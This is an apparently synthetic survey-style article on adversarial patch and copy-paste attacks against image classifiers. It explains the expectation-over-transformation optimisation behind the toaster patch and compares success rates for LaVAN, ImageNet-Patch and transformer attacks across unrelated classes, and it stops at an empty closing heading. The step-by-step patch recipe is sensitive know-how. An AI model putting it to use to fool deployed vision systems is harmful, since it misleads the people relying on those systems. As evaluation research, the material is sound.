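# Adversarial patch and copy-paste attacks on image classifiers, and whether they work between unrelated classes

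## What patch attacks, copy-paste attacks and cross-class success mean

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes an image classifier output a class the attacker has chosen when the patch is placed in a scene. A copy-paste attack tries to get the same result with an ordinary photograph of an everyday object. Both matter for security because anyone can print a sticker or put an object on a table. Researchers also use them to diagnose classifiers, since a pasted object that reliably changes the output shows that the classifier has associated that object with the wrong class.

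Successful attacks differ in how closely the wrong class is related to the right one. Getting a classifier to mistake a violin for a cello is much less surprising than getting it to mistake a violin for a school bus. Published successes are hard to compare on this point because experimenters have pasted different kinds of things and counted success in different ways.

### How a classifier arrives at one label

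An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. The usual list comes from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. Each class corresponds to an entry in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. No class is an ancestor of another, so the list contains "golden retriever" but not "dog". According to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), the dataset has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. There are 50 validation images per class, which is why patch experiments so often test on 50 pictures.

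The last layer of the network has one unit per class. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, treat the weights leading into each unit as a template: the better the features of an image line up with the template, the higher that class's score $z_i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

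The class with the largest probability counts as the classifier's answer.

Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising the score of one class lowers the probability of every other class. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph of a violin a score of 10 for "violin" and 3 for "school bus", with everything else negligible, the probability of "violin" is above 99.9%. If a patch in the corner then raises the "school bus" score to 14, the probability of "violin" drops to about 2%, although its own score has not changed. An attacker can therefore change the prediction without hiding the violin, by making another class score higher.

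The classifier also cannot output "both", and it was trained on images with only one label each, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Their competition dealt with this ambiguity by allowing five guesses per image, but patch experiments usually use only the top guess.

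Such pictures are common. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that 33.3% of the images should have more than one label. Earlier relabelling put the share between 11% and 22%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators began by marking every object they could find. One extreme case, reproduced in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), is labelled "computer mouse" but shows objects from at least 11 other classes.

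Brown, Mané and colleagues, who presented the well-known toaster sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), believe their attack exploits the fact that only one label per image counts as true. They argue that a network therefore has to learn to pick out the most "salient" item in the frame, and that a patch can be more salient than any real object. This is a conjecture, and the relabelling work complicates it a little. Volkov and colleagues found that the single label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the image, and often isn't the visually dominant object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of pictures labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, in which a military uniform takes up more of the view. Training therefore seems to reward distinctiveness at least as much as prominence, which still suits an attacker who wants a small region to determine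 the label for the whole picture.

### Source class, pasted content and target class

A patch replaces the pixels in one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. The older kind of adversarial example changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A patch can be visible, and an attacker may compute it pixel by pixel or choose it.

Copy-paste attacks are the most restricted version. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, define one as the insertion of one natural image into another to cause an unexpected misclassification. (The phrase has another use: in Brunner, Diehl and Knoll (2019), *Copy and Paste*, it names a way of choosing starting points for attacks that then refine the pixels until the change is nearly invisible, which is a different thing.)

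Three terms are enough to describe any of these attacks. The source class is the correct class of the image under attack. The target class is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The pasted content is whatever the inserted patch shows, and it need not belong to either. Some invented cases show why it helps to keep all three apart:

| Source class | Pasted content | Target class | What a success would show |
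|---|---|---|---|
| violin | teapot | cello | A strange association, but between two similar classes |
| violin | teapot | school bus | A crossing between unrelated classes, by way of an unrelated object |
| violin | computed pattern | school bus | A crossing between unrelated classes, with no natural object involved |
| violin | school bus | school bus | Very little, since the picture now contains a school bus |

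An attack can use an unrelated object and still only move the classifier's answer between related classes. When a teapot makes a classifier label violins as cellos, the teapot has nothing to do with either instrument, but both classes are string instruments. Similarly, a baseball pasted beside a grey whale in 2019 changed the answer to great white shark, another large sea animal.

Pasting in the target object itself is the trivial case. Brunner and colleagues argue that an image which visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, and this seems right, because the classifier has named something that is really there. Showing the network the patch on its own can screen out such cases. Casper and colleagues in 2021 called a patch "disguised" only if the network did not report the target class for the patch alone. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics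 for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, were stricter and excluded any photograph for which the target was among the network's ten most likely classes. Neither filter settles the borderline cases. A pasted yellow taxi that makes a network classify violins as school buses isn't a school bus, but it has wheels, windows and the same yellow paint.

### One image, one class, any image

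Attacks also differ in how many images they have to work on. The weakest claim is that a patch changes the classifier's output on one image. A class-universal patch works on images of one source class in general, for example violins on tables, in cases and under chins. A universal patch works on images of any source class.

A single striking image shows that a failure exists but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Suppose a patch fools the classifier on only 2% of violin pictures. Someone who tries it on 50 of them still has about a 64% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.98^{50}$, if the pictures are independent), and that one picture will look as convincing in print as any other. Trying several patches and several positions raises the chance further.

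The most general kind of patch, one that makes images of any class come out as "school bus", must work between unrelated classes, because most of those classes have nothing to do with school buses. A class-universal patch, which works on all images of one class, might not. For example, it might work on every image of a violin but only be able to change the label to "cello", a related class.

### Targeted success and the two kinds of transfer

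A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier reports the class the attacker chose. An untargeted attack succeeds on any wrong answer, which is easy to achieve on ImageNet because many of its classes closely resemble one another.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was already among the network's top five predictions for the clean image. Of the images of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were misclassified as a different canine. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so random wrong answers would have landed there about 13% of the time. Of the bird images, 71.4% were misclassified as a different bird, compared with roughly 6% expected by chance.

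These attacks altered whole images, so the percentages may not hold for patches, but the lesson about counting still applies. Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will alter the network's answer, almost always just swapped the network's first and second choices. An untargeted attack can therefore have a success rate near 100% even if it only produces labels similar to the correct one.

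The word "transfer" has two meanings here. In most of this literature, it means that an image or patch made against one network also fools another. Ozbulak and colleagues call this transfer targeted when the second network outputs the attacker's chosen class, and untargeted when it outputs some other wrong class. But people also say that an attack "transfers" between classes when it makes a network classify one kind of object as a very different kind. The two properties are independent. For example, a patch could make ten different networks classify violins as cellos without crossing between unrelated classes, or it could make only one network classify violins as school buses, which does cross between them.

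### How related are two classes?

"Unrelated" needs a measure, and there are two common kinds.

One way to measure how close two classes are is to use the network's own mistakes. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues in 2022 took all the validation images of class $i$ and averaged the probability that the network gave to class $j$. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. If violin pictures get an average of 5% for "cello" and almost nothing for "school bus", then cello is closer to violin for this network. The averages are specific to one network and need not be symmetric. The network may give "cello" a higher average probability on violin pictures than it gives "violin" on cello pictures.

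The other kind uses a hierarchy of meanings, usually WordNet, and finds the most specific ancestor that two classes share. The more specific that ancestor is, the closer the pair. In an example from *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), a Labrador and a golden retriever share the ancestor "retriever", while a Labrador and a snake share only "vertebrate". There are several ways to measure how specific the ancestor is. Russakovsky and colleagues used its height above the bottom of the tree, and *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) uses its depth below the top.

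In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) compared WordNet similarity with network confusions on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes. They ranked pairs of classes by the average of five WordNet measures and compared that ranking with the confusions of five trained networks. The rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A baseline that used only whether two classes were identical reached 0.21. The WordNet hierarchy therefore carries information about which classes a network will confuse, but the link is fairly loose.

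The disagreements run in both directions:

- Brain coral and jackfruit are far apart in WordNet, one being an animal and the other a fruit, but both have a bumpy surface. Mopuri and colleagues found that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, had learned unusually similar templates for them, and DeepFool flipped one into the other.
- Deer and forest are distant as nouns, but photographs of deer tend to have a forest in the background.
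- An orchid and a sunflower are close in WordNet, since both are flowers, and look quite different.
- "Scuba diver" is one of only three ImageNet classes in the person branch of WordNet, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. A snorkel is a piece of equipment, so the hierarchy separates them widely, even though they presumably turn up in much the same underwater scenes.

The two measures bear on different things, so neither is simply the right one. Confusion is a rough guide to how hard the attack is, because a class that already gets 5% of the probability needs a much smaller boost than one that gets almost none. WordNet distance is closer to how absurd the mistake would seem to a person. The safest examples of a cross-class attack, meaning a targeted attack between unrelated classes, are those where both measures put the two classes far apart. Turning a snorkel into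 a scuba diver would qualify as cross-class on WordNet distance alone, but probably shouldn't count for much.

### Success rates and control patches

In their 2022 work Casper and colleagues define the success rate as the share of patched images that the classifier assigns to the target class, minus the share that it assigns there without the patch. Suppose an experimenter has 50 violin pictures. With the patch, 30 of them come out as "cello"; without it, 1 already did. The success rate is

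$$\frac{30}{50} - \frac{1}{50} = 60\% - 2\% = 58\%.$$

The subtraction matters most for similar classes, which the classifier sometimes confuses without an attack. For violins and school buses, the rate being subtracted will nearly always be zero. Not every study subtracts, and small samples add noise. With 50 images, each image changes the result by two percentage points, and a result around 60% has a standard error of about seven points.

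Some studies report target-class confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the target, instead of success rate. If the target is "cello", a picture with 40% for "cello" and 35% for "violin" counts as a full success because "cello" has the highest probability, but it adds only 0.4 to the total when the confidences are averaged. An average confidence of 50% could mean that every picture gets about 50% for the target, or that half of them get nearly 100% and the rest get nearly 0%.

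Even a carefully measured success rate doesn't show why a patch worked, because any patch also hides part of the picture. In the 2022 experiments, the patch covered about 15% of it. A patch that lands on a violin lowers the score for "violin", so the classifier may choose the runner-up instead, which may well be "cello". A control patch of noise, with the same size and positions, shows how much of the effect comes from damage to the picture alone. This control is most useful when the source and target classes are similar.

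A plain photograph of the target object serves as a control, testing whether the patch does more than the object itself would. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than their computed patch. In 2021, Casper and colleagues pasted resized photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other images and got an average target-class confidence of 0.0024. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would give 0.001. Success with such a photograph would prove little, but in practice a small picture of the target usually fails to change the classifier's answer.

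Controls also have to go through the same selection as the patches they are compared with. The 2022 search tried 300 candidate photographs for each pair of classes and kept the best ten. Such selection will raise the average score of almost any collection of pictures, so Casper and colleagues screened their control patches, cut from the centres of target-class photographs, at the same ratio.

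## The toaster patch of 2017

By 2017 researchers could already push classifiers between unrelated classes, but they had to design a new pattern for each object or person. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for somebody else. One man, in frames designed for his face, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich about 88% of the time. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which made a road-sign classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. Both classes are road signs, but a sticker made with the same method also led an ImageNet network to label a coffee mug "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs. Athalye,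 Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made an ImageNet network classify it as a rifle, a class they had picked at random, in 82 of 100 photographs.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint pattern that changed the label of most images when they added it to every pixel. On six ImageNet networks, such patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels. The attacker couldn't choose the new label, because the algorithm searched only for a change of label. Most images ended up in a few dominant classes.

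Brown and colleagues at Google wanted a pattern that would make a classifier give any image the label the attacker chose. To achieve this, they let the patch be visible and use whatever colours worked best. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the scene, and can share the finished patch as a file for others to print.

### How the optimisation works

The program looks for the patch $p$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

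$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch (not a probability, as in the softmax formula), $x$ is an image from a training set, $l$ is a location, and $t$ is a transformation, meaning a scale and a rotation. $A$ is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it over the image at that location, $\hat{y}$ is the target class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws of $x$, $l$ and $t$. The formula does not include the source class, and it defines the best patch as the one that gives "toaster" the highest average log-probability over random images, locations, scales and rotations.

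Athalye and colleagues had introduced this kind of averaging under the name "expectation over transformation". They averaged over viewpoints, lighting and camera noise for a single object, and penalised visible changes to it. Brown and colleagues dropped the penalty and averaged over images as well.

*Code from Adversarial Patch*, the notebook in which Brown and colleagues published their program, shows what one step of the optimisation involves:

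1. The program takes the current patch, which starts out as a plain grey disc, and draws a batch of ordinary images at random.
2. For each image it picks a random position, a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, and a random size between a tenth of the image's width and the full width. It pastes the patch in accordingly.
3. The network computes the probability of "toaster" for every patched image, and the program averages the logarithms.
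4. Working backwards through the network, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect that average.
5. It shifts all the patch's pixels a little in the direction that raises the average. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The notebook repeats this 500 times for a single network, with new images and positions each time.

The averaging is what makes the patch independent of the source class. For one image, the direction in which step 5 moves the patch is

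$$\nabla_p \log \Pr(\hat{y}) = \nabla_p z_{\hat{y}} - \sum_j \Pr(j)\, \nabla_p z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$. The first term raises the "toaster" score. The sum lowers the scores of whichever classes the network currently favours, so on a picture of a violin it mostly lowers "violin", and on a picture of a whale it mostly lowers "grey whale". Across many random images, every picture contributes a pull towards "toaster", but only about one in a thousand contributes a pull away from "violin". Changes that help only against one particular background also tend to cancel out. What accumulates is whatever raises the "toaster" score nearly everywhere.

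The logarithm also helps, because raising the probability of "toaster" from 0.1% to 1% on one image adds as much to the objective as raising it from 10% to 100% on another. Images on which the patch already works can add almost nothing more, so the later steps depend mainly on the images where it still fails.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested both versions. They first optimised a small square of noise for one image and one position. When they shifted the square by a single pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. The square also failed on other images unless they copied a border of the surrounding image with it. When they instead drew a random image and position at every step, as Brown and colleagues had done, their patches worked on images not used in the optimisation.

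### Success rates and patch size

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They made their patches in three ways:

- In the single-model attack, they computed a patch against one network and tested it on the same network.
- In the ensemble attack, they computed one patch against all five networks together and averaged its success over the five.
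- In the black-box attack, they computed a patch against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth, which they had not used. The published code holds out VGG19.

"Adversarial Patch" tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images and counting how often the network's top answer was "toaster". This count includes images that the network would have labeled "toaster" without the patch, but that hardly matters because only about one ImageNet picture in a thousand shows a toaster. With 400 images, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the results are much less noisy than they would be with 50 images.

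The results are curves of success rate against patch size. Karmon and colleagues take them to show that, when the attacker has access to the network, a patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A disc of that area is a little over a third as wide as the image. The patches also worked on the held-out network, reliably once they were large enough.

The patch needs part of this area because it has to work on any image. An earlier attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed only one pixel, but they searched for that pixel separately for each image, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. According to Karmon and colleagues, the one-pixel attack produced a wrong answer on about 70% of the images but reached a chosen class on only 20% to 30%.

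Brown and colleagues also made a disguised version of the patch by adding a term to the objective that penalised differences from a tie-dye pattern, and by laying a peace sign over it. This version kept much of its effectiveness but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues put the size at about 35% of the image for a similar success rate, or a disc two thirds as wide as the picture.

The disguised patch matters for the question of whether attacks work between unrelated classes because ordinary computed patches tend to look a bit like their target, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier workshop version of the paper. A sceptic could therefore say that the undisguised patch is just a strange drawing of a toaster, which the network correctly recognises, but that objection is much weaker for a tie-dye disc with a peace sign on it.

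### The printed sticker

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. VGG16 assigned "banana" a probability of 97% before they added the patch and "toaster" 99% afterwards, although the banana was still in full view.

This shows that the patch can survive printing and photography, which the digital tests could not establish. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the paper reports probabilities for one tabletop scene, and VGG16 was one of the five networks the team used to compute the patch. The printed sticker also works best when close to upright. It comes with instructions to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical, which fits the range of rotations in the published code.

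In a harder test, the team tried a printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones, without access to the app's neural network. They found "some transferability", but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the image, and they gave no success rate. They suggest that optimising the colours for printing, as Sharif and colleagues did with their eyeglasses, might have improved the result. The test concerns transfer between models rather than between classes.

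### The photograph of a real toaster

For comparison, Brown and colleagues also pasted a photograph of a real toaster into the test images, at random positions and over the same range of sizes. The photograph was far less effective than any of the computed patches.

The toaster photograph hides as much of the original picture as a computed patch of the same size, so damage to the picture can't explain the "toaster" label. If adding a toaster to the scene were enough, the photograph should have done about as well as the patch. The optimisation must therefore have found something that the networks respond to more strongly than to a toaster.

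Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, found the same ordering with other targets. They chose 10 target classes at random and computed a patch for each, using 999 training images, one from every class except the target. They then pasted each patch into a separate set of images that also excluded the target class. Both their own patches and those of Brown and colleagues outperformed a pasted photograph of the target object. However, they define success as any incorrect answer, so their curves may include images that the classifier assigned to a wrong class other than the target.

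The control is also limited because it is a single photograph, while the computed patch is the product of hundreds of rounds of improvement. Brunner and colleagues show that plain photographs can fool a classifier when the attacker can select among many cut-outs. They cut the most distinctive regions out of several pictures of the target class, pasted them over the image under attack at random sizes and positions, and tried up to 50 of these combinations on the classifier. They typically found one that worked within the first 10. In their example, they pasted part of a lion over a water bottle. Their task is much easier, since the cut-out only has to work once, on one image, and the attacker can keep trying. Still, their result means that the poor performance of one toaster photograph is not an upper limit on what photographs can do.

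The result is still discouraging for copy-paste attacks. If a pasted photograph of a toaster seldom makes a network classify an image as "toaster", a photograph of an unrelated object should usually work even less often, unless the network has learned an odd association between that object and toasters.

### The saliency explanation

Brown and colleagues believe that the patch works because it is more "salient" to the network than any real object. Their experiment shows that the patch outweighs everything else in the picture. If "salient" means only that, the explanation restates the result. It explains the result only if salience can be measured separately, and attempts to measure it have produced conflicting results.

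The 2018 paper *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* supports the idea at first. It uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a given answer. When an image contains an adversarial patch, the heatmap for the target class highlights the patch very strongly.

Karmon and colleagues found the opposite with a different test. They took 2,800 images with patches in the bottom right corner and calculated which pixels would have to change to undo the attack. In one case, a network had labelled a sports car "iPod" with 98% confidence. The repair strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost untouched. Across all the images, the region with the most repair activity overlapped the patch in 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the kind of patch and the measure. A region chosen at random would have overlapped it in 2% to 3% of cases.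 They concluded that the patch is often not very salient to the network.

This probably does not refute the saliency account. Only the patch changed in these images, so it caused the wrong answer regardless of the repair test's result. The test finds the easiest way to restore the answer "sports car", which may well be to strengthen the car. The Grad-CAM evidence has a similar weakness, since the same 2018 paper also describes patches optimised to suppress the heatmap over their own location. If such a patch still changes the answer, the heatmap has missed the true cause. Moreover, Karmon and colleagues tested their own patches, which covered about 2% of the image, not the larger toaster sticker.

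An object detector, unlike a classifier, marks and labels each object in a scene separately. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster and still recognise everything else. *DPatch* (2018) tried the toaster patch on a detector called Faster R-CNN, which still recognised all the objects in the example image. This agrees with their prediction about the other objects. It provides little evidence on whether a detector would label the patch as a toaster, because the example shows no effect of the patch, and the patch had not been computed against a detector.

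Something like the saliency account has to be true for networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image, because a patch can then reach only a few of the features. *PatchGuard* (2020) points out that an attacker on such a network has to create a small region of abnormally high values, and its defence finds and masks that region. The five networks in the toaster experiment do not have this restriction. Even so, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) states as fact that the patch makes models look only at the most salient item and ignore the remaining pixels.

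### How far the patch crossed between classes

The success rates don't depend on whether the saliency explanation is right, and they are strong evidence that the patch works on images from classes unrelated to toasters. Brown and colleagues drew their test images at random from ImageNet. A few of its classes, such as "waffle iron" and "microwave", are related to toasters, but most are things like dogs, birds, vehicles and musical instruments.

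A rough calculation shows how little the related classes could have contributed. Suppose, generously, that 100 of the 1,000 classes are related to toasters, and that the patch worked on every picture of them. To reach 90% overall, it would still have had to work on about 89% of the pictures from the other 900 classes:

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.89$$

The paper doesn't break its results down by source class, so the patch may have worked much less often on some classes than on others. But the overall rate is too high for the patch to have worked mainly on toaster-like objects. The banana is a less clear example of an attack between unrelated classes than the random images are, because bananas and toasters are often found in the same kitchens.

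The evidence on target classes is much more limited. The abstract says the method can make a classifier output any target class, but the paper reports success rates only for "toaster". A comment in the published code suggests trying "banana" or "Pembroke Welsh corgi" but gives no results for either. Toasters might be an unusually easy target, for example because a small, shiny, compact object fits well inside a disc. This is less of a worry because Gittings and colleagues used 10 random targets, and later experimenters tried many more, including 250 in one rerun of the method.

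## Optimised patches since 2018 and the classes they target

The toaster experiments showed that a computed patch works on images from almost any source class, but they measured success for only one target. Two later sets of patches, LaVAN and ImageNet-Patch, add 24 targets. Their results also show that success depends heavily on the network under attack, and that it is easy to mistake a loss of accuracy for a successful targeted attack.

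### LaVAN: 14 targets and a patch in the corner

Karmon and colleagues wanted to find blind spots in classifiers rather than make a sticker, so their patches didn't have to survive printing and could be much smaller than the toaster patch. In LaVAN, short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", the patch is 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or about 2% of the area. They attacked one network, Inception-v3, and put the patch near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. When a large patch is placed at random, the network may misclassify the image because the patch hides the object. Using a small patch near a corner removes that explanation.

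They first computed a separate patch for each of about 100 random combinations of image, target class and corner. The patch pixels could be brighter or darker than any real image allows. The network ranked the target class first in 91% of cases, and gave it a probability of at least 90% in 79% of cases. In the published examples, the network classifies a lifeboat as a Scotch terrier and a submarine as a bonnet. Since the targets were random, most must have been unrelated to the image's original class.

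They then computed universal patches for 14 targets: baseball, rooster, iPod, jaguar, kite (the bird), milk can, mitten, monitor, muzzle, rock beauty (a fish), tiger cat, tree frog, volcano and vulture. They tested each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. With unrestricted pixel values, the target was the top answer 89% of the time. With values that a screen can display, the target was the top answer 74.1% of the time and the network was wrong 78.9% of the time, so nearly all of its errors were the target class.

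The finished patches look somewhat like miniature versions of their targets, with recognisable fur, eyes and beaks, so the objection to the toaster patch, that the network has recognised a strange drawing of the target, applies here too. But each patch fills 2% of the picture and leaves the real object in full view. A resemblance that a person can see is also not enough to explain the effect, because small photographs of a target class did almost nothing when Casper and colleagues pasted them into other images in 2021.

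### Which pairs of classes were hard

Karmon and colleagues also published something that the toaster paper lacks, a table of results for every combination of 40 source classes and the 14 targets. It gives the average target-class confidence for the displayable patches, not the success rate. A few of its rows and columns are enough to show the pattern:

| Source class | Baseball | Jaguar | Vulture | Monitor | Volcano |
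|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| minivan | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| iPod | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| hummingbird | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| brown bear | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| academic gown | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results depended heavily on the target class. Across all 40 source classes, the baseball patch averaged about 0.93 and the volcano patch about 0.11. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch works better for a class with distinctive local structure, such as the stitching and curve of a baseball, than for one that depends on the layout of a whole scene.

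A more recent attack that does not use patches shows a similar spread. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that universal targeted attacks on three networks trained on CIFAR-100 succeeded on 81% to 92% of images when the target was "tiger", but on only 15% to 27% when it was "road". Its explanation is that networks recognise some classes by colours or other coarse features that an attack has trouble imitating. Roads and volcanoes are plausibly both such classes.

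How closely the source and target were related made hardly any difference. In the published LaVAN values, the jaguar patch averaged about 0.80 on the 13 animal source classes and 0.77 on the other 27, while the vulture patch averaged 0.70 and 0.66. The brown bear is the only mammal among the sources, and so the jaguar's closest relative, yet its image was among the hardest to get classified as a jaguar. A minivan was much easier. If these patches worked by pushing the network towards a class to which it already gave some probability, the bear should have been easy.

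The individual values may be unreliable. If the table uses the same 100 test images as the overall success rates, each source class has only two or three pictures, and the row for "academic gown" may reflect one unusually clear photograph. The averages over many classes are more reliable, but they come from a single network and a patch in a fixed corner.

### ImageNet-Patch: ten targets and 127 networks

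Computing a new patch for every network takes time, so Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, published ten finished patches that anyone can paste into test images. Their targets are:

- soap dispenser
- cornet
- plate
- banana
- cup
- typewriter keyboard
- electric guitar
- hair spray
- sock
- cellular phone

The method is essentially the one used for the toaster patch. Each patch is a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or about 5% of the area. Pintor and colleagues computed it against three networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). At every step, the program changed the patch to reduce the three networks' total error. Exploiting a quirk of only one network does little to reduce that total, so the finished patch should be more likely to work on networks outside the group.

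Pintor and colleagues trained the patches on only 20 images, each from a different class and none from the target class. To test them, they pasted each of the ten patches into the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures and ran the resulting 50,000 images through 127 networks.

They measured robust accuracy and success rate separately, though many studies conflate them. Robust accuracy is the share of patched images that the network still labels correctly. Success rate is the share that it assigns to the target class, without subtracting the share of unpatched images that it already assigns to that class.

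The target was the top answer for 61.0% of images with SqueezeNet, 43.1% with ResNet-18 and 25.6% with AlexNet, the three networks used to make the patches. The SqueezeNet result is strong evidence that the patches work between unrelated classes. If a tenth of the images were related to the target, as in the rough calculation for the toaster patch, the success rate on the rest would be at least about 57%.

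The patches greatly reduced accuracy on networks that were not used to make them, but these networks classified few images as the target class. GoogLeNet's accuracy dropped from 69.7% to 46.9%, but it classified only 9.0% of images as the target. At least 13.8% of all images therefore changed from the correct label to a wrong label other than the target. MobileNet's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, and it classified 1.7% of images as the target.

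The gap was widest for networks with adversarial training, which are trained on deliberately altered images to make them harder to fool. The three that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail lost between 13 and 16 points of accuracy, with targeted success rates of only 0.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy alone would suggest a fairly effective attack, even though it failed almost completely at producing the target class.

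On GoogLeNet, the target class was among the top five answers for 32.6% of patched images and among the top ten for 48.2%. The patch often raised the target class's score, but not enough to make it the top answer.

### The same patches on other networks in 2026

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) reused the ten patches on ten ImageNet classifiers. They tested on 5,000 validation images from a 100-class version of ImageNet, so the accuracies are not directly comparable with those above. Pintor and colleagues had computed the patches against the first three networks in the table.

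| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.62% | 8.38% | 26.26% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.08% | 29.78% | 46.11% |
| SqueezeNet | 66.62% | 10.45% | 58.00% |
| VGG-16 | 78.30% | 46.45% | 11.74% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.46% | 47.39% | 10.93% |
| Xception | 74.94% | 38.88% | 8.33% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 7.04% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.06% | 51.62% | 4.49% |
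| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 0.71% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74% | 83.71% | 0.67% |

The last two are vision transformers, which divide the image into small square tiles and compute each tile's features using those of other tiles. The other eight are convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The patches reduced the transformers' accuracy by only about two points, and fewer than one image in a hundred was classified as the target.

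Kumar and Agarwal also added random noise to the patched images, and the targeted success rates went up. With one common kind of noise, the rate rose from 7.04% to 27.72% on ResNet-50 and from 0.71% to 4.14% on ViT-B/16. Random noise should not favour socks or electric guitars over other classes, so the extra successes probably come from the patch. The noise probably weakens the evidence for the source class across the whole picture, so the patch has less to outweigh.

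The low figures for transformers show that patches computed against three older convolutional networks rarely make a transformer predict the target class. This measures transfer between models, so it doesn't establish whether a patch computed against a transformer can work between unrelated classes. Testing that requires optimising a patch against the transformer itself.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn an ordinary seed picture into a patch that still looks like the seed but raises the attacked classifier's probability for a chosen target class. They placed the patch where a Grad-CAM heatmap, computed on a separate ResNet-50, was strongest. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, they report targeted success of 98.4% on ViT-B/16 and 99.3% on Swin-B/16, another transformer. They also cite an earlier attack by Shao, which produced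 universal patches for random positions and reached up to 97.1% on ViT-B/16.

So transformers are not immune to targeted patches, but the success of the 2025 patches depended heavily on their position. At random positions, the 2% patch made ViT-B/16 predict the target class on only 2.7% of images, and Swin-B/16 on 6.7%. A patch four times as large, also at random positions, succeeded on 87.9% of images with ViT-B/16 but only 44.2% with the larger ViT-L/16. The toaster patch had to work at any position, so the headline figures of about 99% for the 2025 patches are for an easier task.

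In most of the successful settings, the classifier also classified the patch alone as the target class, so these patches would fail the "disguise" test that Casper and colleagues used in 2021. The source and target classes are unrelated, but the pasted content already looks like the target to a network.

Kazoom and colleagues break down their main results by network, patch size and placement, but not by class. Where the average success rate is near 99%, the patches probably did not fail regularly on any source or target class, provided the images and targets were varied. Where the average is 44%, success could differ widely between classes, as in the LaVAN table, where one target nearly always works and another hardly ever does.

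### Traffic signs as a contrasting case

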